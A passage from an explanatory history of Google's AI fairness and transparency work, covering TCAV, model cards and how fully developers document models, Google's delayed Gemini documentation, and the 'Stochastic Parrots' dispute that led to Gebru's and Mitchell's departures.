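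3. For each zebra photograph, they calculate whether moving the layer's activity slightly in the direction $v$ would raise the network's score for "zebra".

If $f(x)$ is the layer's activity for photograph $x$, and $h$ is the zebra score computed from it, the third step checks whether

$$\nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v > 0$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which shifting the model's internal activations slightly toward a concept, such as stripes, would increase its output for "zebra". Repeating the process with different random pictures helps rule out chance results. Like the fast adversarial attack, the calculation uses gradients, but it measures the effect of changing a concept that people can name instead of thousands of separate pixels.

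Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and TCAV suggested that the model was giving weight to a sign more typical of moderate disease. A doctor could recognise this kind of error and explain it to an engineer. Both this success and the What-If Tool's came from Google, so they are better evidence that the tools can find faults than that they were widely used.

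### Model cards

PAIR's tools helped people who already had access to a model or its data. Someone choosing a model built by another company often knew little about it beyond its average accuracy. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with every model. The paper suggested nine sections for this document and filled them in for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

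| Section | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|
| Model details | A neural network by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018 |
| Intended use | Finding smiling photos or adding cartoon smiles, but not judging emotion |
| Factors | Gender and age, as annotators judged them from appearance |
| Metrics | Four kinds of error rate |
| Evaluation data | Test images from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
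| Training data | Other images from CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | No information on race or skin type, and only two gender categories |

The error rates were between 4% and 14%. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed real smiles more often among men overall. A model that missed real smiles equally often in each group would meet the 2016 definition of equality of opportunity, so readers can use a card like this to check whether a model meets it.

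Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for combinations of groups because results for each group separately can hide a problem. They cited a lawsuit against General Motors that failed in 1976. The company's secretaries were white women, and its Black factory workers were men. The judges reasoned that because the company hired women and Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women.

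Their second example was a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth performed much more evenly. A card for the first version would have misled users of the fifth, so each release needs its own card. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and also recommended outside audits.

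### How fully developers fill them in

Model cards remained in use after Mitchell and Gebru left Google, and spread well beyond the company. Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models, adopted the name for its model description pages. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 of these cards using data from October 2022. Fewer than half of the models on the site had one, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

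Developers wrote most often about training, which the researchers' keyword search found as a section in 74.3% of cards. It found a section on limitations in 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. Even the cards that gave test results tended to give a single average for everyone, the practice Mitchell and colleagues had hoped to change.

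For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read 132 documents by hand, including 30 that did not claim to be model cards. Of the 22 kinds of information they checked for, 18 appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% explained when not to use the model, and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% gave measurements to support that discussion.

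Companies' model cards were among the most complete, but those on Hugging Face were no better overall than documentation that never mentioned model cards. Google had also released software to help developers produce cards, but Bhat and colleagues found only one project on GitHub that used it and had a real card.

Lack of time is only part of the explanation. One of Liang's coauthors wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. The developers could presumably have written them faster, though testing a model on different groups of people takes much longer than describing it. With the new cards, downloads of the 42 models rose moderately compared with those of similar models.

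In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found some mention of bias and fairness in about 60% of a later sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, although it was often superficial. This looks somewhat better, but the samples and methods differ too much to show that practice has improved.

### Google's cards for Gemini

In July 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on major new models, including their effects on fairness and bias. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the card was still missing, a week after Google had told them it was "forthcoming".

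Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its safety information "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller report with the final version of the model. A longer report appeared in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, so that calling it a "preview" would not delay its documentation. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people had been using the model for weeks before Google published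 its model card, and for about three months before it published the longer report.

Google was quicker with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing the card on 18 November 2025, the day it released the model. Mamirov and colleagues found detailed sections in it on training data, design and safety tests. But Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI companies on disclosure, gave Google a zero for describing how it uses data from its own products in training.

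Mitchell and colleagues wanted the essential facts in one short document, but some later cards are harder to use because they refer readers to earlier cards. *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, Google DeepMind's card for a model from August 2026, lists a few of the model's limitations and refers the reader to the card for version 3.6 for the rest. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* in turn refers the reader to the card for version 3.5.

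Google now publishes far more than a model card for its most capable models. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). The model's entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an online index, is dated 13 October, though that may be the date of an update. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, most of them about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control.

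Priorities have changed outside Google too. Mamirov and colleagues drew on European law and an earlier Stanford index to build a scoring system for AI documentation. Out of 100 points, they gave 5 to the risk of cyberattacks, 5 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 3 to tests for fairness and bias.

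## The Ethical AI dispute and the move into Google DeepMind

Mitchell and Gebru, who had introduced model cards together, left Google within three months of a dispute over a paper. They had written it with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. The paper reviewed existing criticisms of large language models and contained no new experiments. At the time, Google was using one such model, BERT, in its search engine.

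### What the paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models had become too big. BERT had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. Switch-C, a Google model from 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes of training text.

Training such models takes a lot of electricity. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and collaborators that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They objected above all that the people harmed by climate change are often not the people the models serve. The Maldives, for example, may be under water by 2100, but companies build their largest models for English, not Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

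They also argued that a huge collection of text is not necessarily representative. OpenAI gathered the training data for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the bias worse. The developers of the dataset behind Switch-C threw out every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual. This removed pornography, but probably also pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document. Gebru had proposed similar documentation while at Microsoft.

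Their third concern was that making large models do well on tests of language understanding took researchers' time away from methods that need less data or that work for more languages. About a quarter of the papers they sampled from three leading language conferences cited BERT.

Finally, they argued that people mistake fluent text for understanding. A language model learns which words tend to go together but, in their view, has no access to what the words mean. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability. Readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do when they listen to another person. Misplaced trust can do damage, as it did in 2017, when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them" in Hebrew.

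### The claim about understanding in 2026

The claim about understanding has held up poorly. Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on tests of it, and suspected the models of cheating. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). It published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof's coherence therefore does not depend on a generous human reader, and the models were not stitching words together haphazardly, whatever else they were doing.

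Defenders of the paper could reply that newer models also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so they are no longer the pure text predictors of 2021. They could add that a correct proof does not show that a model means anything by its words in the way a person trying to communicate does. Both replies are reasonable, but they defend a narrower claim than the paper made. Bender and colleagues also suggested that, because language models lack understanding, building ever larger ones might be a dead end for research, which now looks wrong.

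The proof does not affect the paper's other claims, including those about whose writing makes up the training data, whether anyone can document that data, and who suffers from the emissions. Better models may make misplaced trust more common, since people are less likely to check for errors when most of the output is right.

### From approval to departure

The paper began in September 2020, when, according to Simonite, Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of language models without inviting anyone from the Ethical AI team. Gebru then asked Bender whether she had written about the ethics of these models, and they decided to work together. Dean knew about the draft by October and told Gebru that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

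Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and Google approved it a day later, Vice reported. In late November, Kacholia called Gebru into a video meeting at short notice. She told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google team's names from it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

Kacholia also gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults, but told him to read it to Gebru and not to send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. The next day, Gebru sent a six-page response that asked how she might revise the paper. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would withdraw the paper or remove the names.

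On 1 December, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered Kacholia to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave Google once she had time to make sure that her team would not be too unsettled.

The second email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full. Gebru described the order to retract the paper and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because "it doesn't make a difference". She suggested looking for ways to put outside pressure on Google's leaders.

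Kacholia rejected the deal on 2 December and ended Gebru's employment. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a protest letter, according to MIT Technology Review. The Swaddle reported that the signatories accused Google of "unprecedented research censorship" and a "retaliatory firing". The rest of the team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to demand an apology, Gebru's reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment.

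Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021. On 18 February it announced that Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, would take over the Ethical AI team and other fairness teams. Croak would report to Dean, and Kacholia would no longer oversee these researchers, according to Fortune (2021). Croak had sat on an internal panel that reviewed sensitive technology and had asked Gebru for a copy of the paper the previous autumn. Google fired Mitchell the day after the announcement.

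Bengio, whom both women considered an ally, resigned on 6 April. Grant and colleagues reported that the reorganisation had reduced his responsibilities, but that his farewell email did not mention the dispute. He had worked at Google for 14 years and later joined Apple.

### Resigned or fired

Google's claim that Gebru resigned rests on her email to Kacholia. Dean told staff that the email set conditions for her staying, including that Google tell her the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted about the paper. He said that if Google refused, she would leave and "work on an end date". Google refused, and Dean wrote that the company accepted her decision to resign.

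But Gebru had not chosen a date. She said she had asked to discuss one after her holiday and wanted time to prepare her team. Kacholia wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects", not because of the conditions but because parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

"Fired" describes Gebru's departure better than "resigned", although her ultimatum gave Google the opportunity. She had offered to leave later if her conditions were not met, and Google made her leave immediately. Google also cited misconduct, which a company does not usually need to do when it accepts a resignation.

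### Poor scholarship or unwelcome conclusions

Dean wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He complained that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research that had made them much more efficient, and that it raised the problem of bias without covering recent attempts to reduce it. At a staff meeting in February, he said it was problematic to cite energy data that was "off by close to a factor of a hundred". BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), a Reuters story, quoted the remark from a recording.

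Dean had reason to worry about the energy figures. The estimate of 284 tonnes was for neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many possible designs for a network. Strubell's team estimated that training BERT, the model Google used in search, once emitted 1,438 pounds, or about two-thirds of a tonne. The most striking number in the paper was therefore more than 400 times the figure for an ordinary BERT training run. The published version mentions both estimates, but a reader could easily take the larger one as typical.

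Authors normally fix gaps in a literature review by revising the paper. The draft had 128 references, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. The draft mentioned some work on smaller models and on measuring bias, but argued that these efforts were not enough. Bender said she was open to adding more references. According to Information Age, 28 colleagues had already reviewed the draft. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that Google had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

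The document that Bengio read aloud suggests that Google had other worries. By Gebru's account, which draws on notes she took at the time, the document described the paper as too bleak and claimed that Google's own language models were "engineered to avoid" the problems it raised. Gebru also recalled Kacholia saying that product leaders were among those who found the work unacceptable. One Google employee told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with responsible AI groups that had closer ties to product teams.

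Dean wrote that he and Kacholia made the final decision, but it is still unclear who first objected. They may have sincerely thought the paper one-sided. That would explain asking for changes, but not ordering the paper withdrawn or refusing to give its authors the criticisms in writing. Google said managers were less open with Gebru because they feared she would spread their feedback around the company.

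### Was research review applied evenly?

Dean said that the authors shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, and that Google required two weeks for review. Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group, used data from internal reviews to dispute his account of the rule. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it, and that in two months they had sent her only requests for updates. Google had approved the paper in October despite the short notice.

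Other researchers also had trouble with review. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), another Reuters story, reported that Google had added a further check that year, which employees said began in June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. Other sensitive topics included China, Israel, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Reuters found at least three papers that Google had asked authors to soften.

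| Subject of the paper | What changed |
|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | The draft warned of disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. The published version said such systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and did not mention YouTube. |
| Understanding a foreign language | The authors toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. |
| Extracting training data from language models | The authors removed a discussion of how leaks of personal or copyrighted text might break the law. |

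A senior manager told the researchers who wrote the first paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. Nicholas Carlini, a coauthor of the third, later emailed hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. They had required him to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and to delete references to Google's technology. Google denied trying to control the paper's tone, and said some of its legal terms were inaccurate. That could explain why the lawyers removed the word "breach", but it is unlikely to explain why they objected to "dangers".

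These cases suggest that review protected Google's image whoever the author was. But Gebru's treatment was unusual, because the other authors could negotiate over wording and then publish. She blamed racism and sexism, and asked in her email whether colleagues had ever received feedback on a paper through a "privileged and confidential document to HR". Managers may also have been wary of her after earlier arguments about how Google treated women and handled a harassment complaint. There is not enough public evidence to separate these explanations, and Reuters could not determine whether her paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

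Fairness research had met extra resistance at Google long before 2020. Managers held up the 2016 paper on equality of opportunity for months while they debated whether the company should discuss discrimination by computers in public. When Mitchell wrote a paper on detecting smiles, she met repeatedly with lawyers about how to discuss race and gender.

### Why Google dismissed Mitchell

Google said that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving files outside the company, including "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" (The Business Standard, *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*). Its investigation began on 19 January, and Google said that both its investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action.

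Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about the "problematic firing" of Gebru. According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), she had used automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Her stated motive does not contradict Google's claim that she moved files.

Many companies would dismiss an employee for sending out confidential documents. But Mitchell had also been criticising Google in public for weeks, and Google gave her team little explanation when it told them of the dismissal, according to a person familiar with the meeting. She may have broken the rules, and Google may also have been glad to lose a critic.

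### What Google changed

On the day it fired Mitchell, Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure. It did not release the findings. Dean apologised for not handling the situation "with more sensitivity", but not for the decision itself.

Google promised to tie the pay of vice presidents and more senior executives partly to diversity goals, to hire more staff to work on retaining employees, and to introduce new procedures for sensitive departures. It also promised to simplify the process for publishing research. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said that a new questionnaire would assess the risks of each project by the end of June, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing". He asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules.

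A Google source later told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The reform was supposed to make publishing easier for most researchers, but a paper like "Stochastic Parrots" could therefore face more reviewers than before.

Google also lost support outside the company because of the dispute. The conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario turned down a $60,000 grant. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to question Google's commitment to preventing harm from AI. Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would help them argue that Google could police itself. By June 2021, Gebru was raising money for an independent research institute.

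### Where the teams went

On 20 April 2023 Google announced that Brain would join DeepMind in a new unit, Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. In *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), Hassabis told staff that building more capable AI safely required greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decision-making. Ghahramani joined the new unit's research leadership.

Google Research remained a separate division and kept its Responsible AI teams for the next year. In April 2024, Google announced that it would move them to Google DeepMind, the main developer of the Gemini models. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that they should be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group, where it was spending more on testing AI. Pichai said the changes would make it clearer who was responsible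 at each stage and help pass lessons from products to the people building models.

The same reorganisation moved Google Research's remaining model-building teams to Google DeepMind. Google Research kept computing systems, basic work on machine learning and algorithms, and applied science.

Mitchell's experience shows why being close to developers can help. Product teams often had no engineers to spare for her group's proposals, so she sometimes wrote the code for safeguards herself. But the Ethical AI team's looser ties to the business had left it free to ask broader questions. Pichai ended his note by telling all staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He did not direct this at the Responsible AI teams, but Gebru and Mitchell had campaigned openly, alongside their research, over how Google treated its staff.

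The researchers who studied adversarial examples at Brain joined Google DeepMind in the 2023 merger, unless they had already left. It is less clear where PAIR ended up, because neither Hassabis nor Pichai mentioned it in their announcements, and Pichai did not list the individual Responsible AI teams that moved in 2024.
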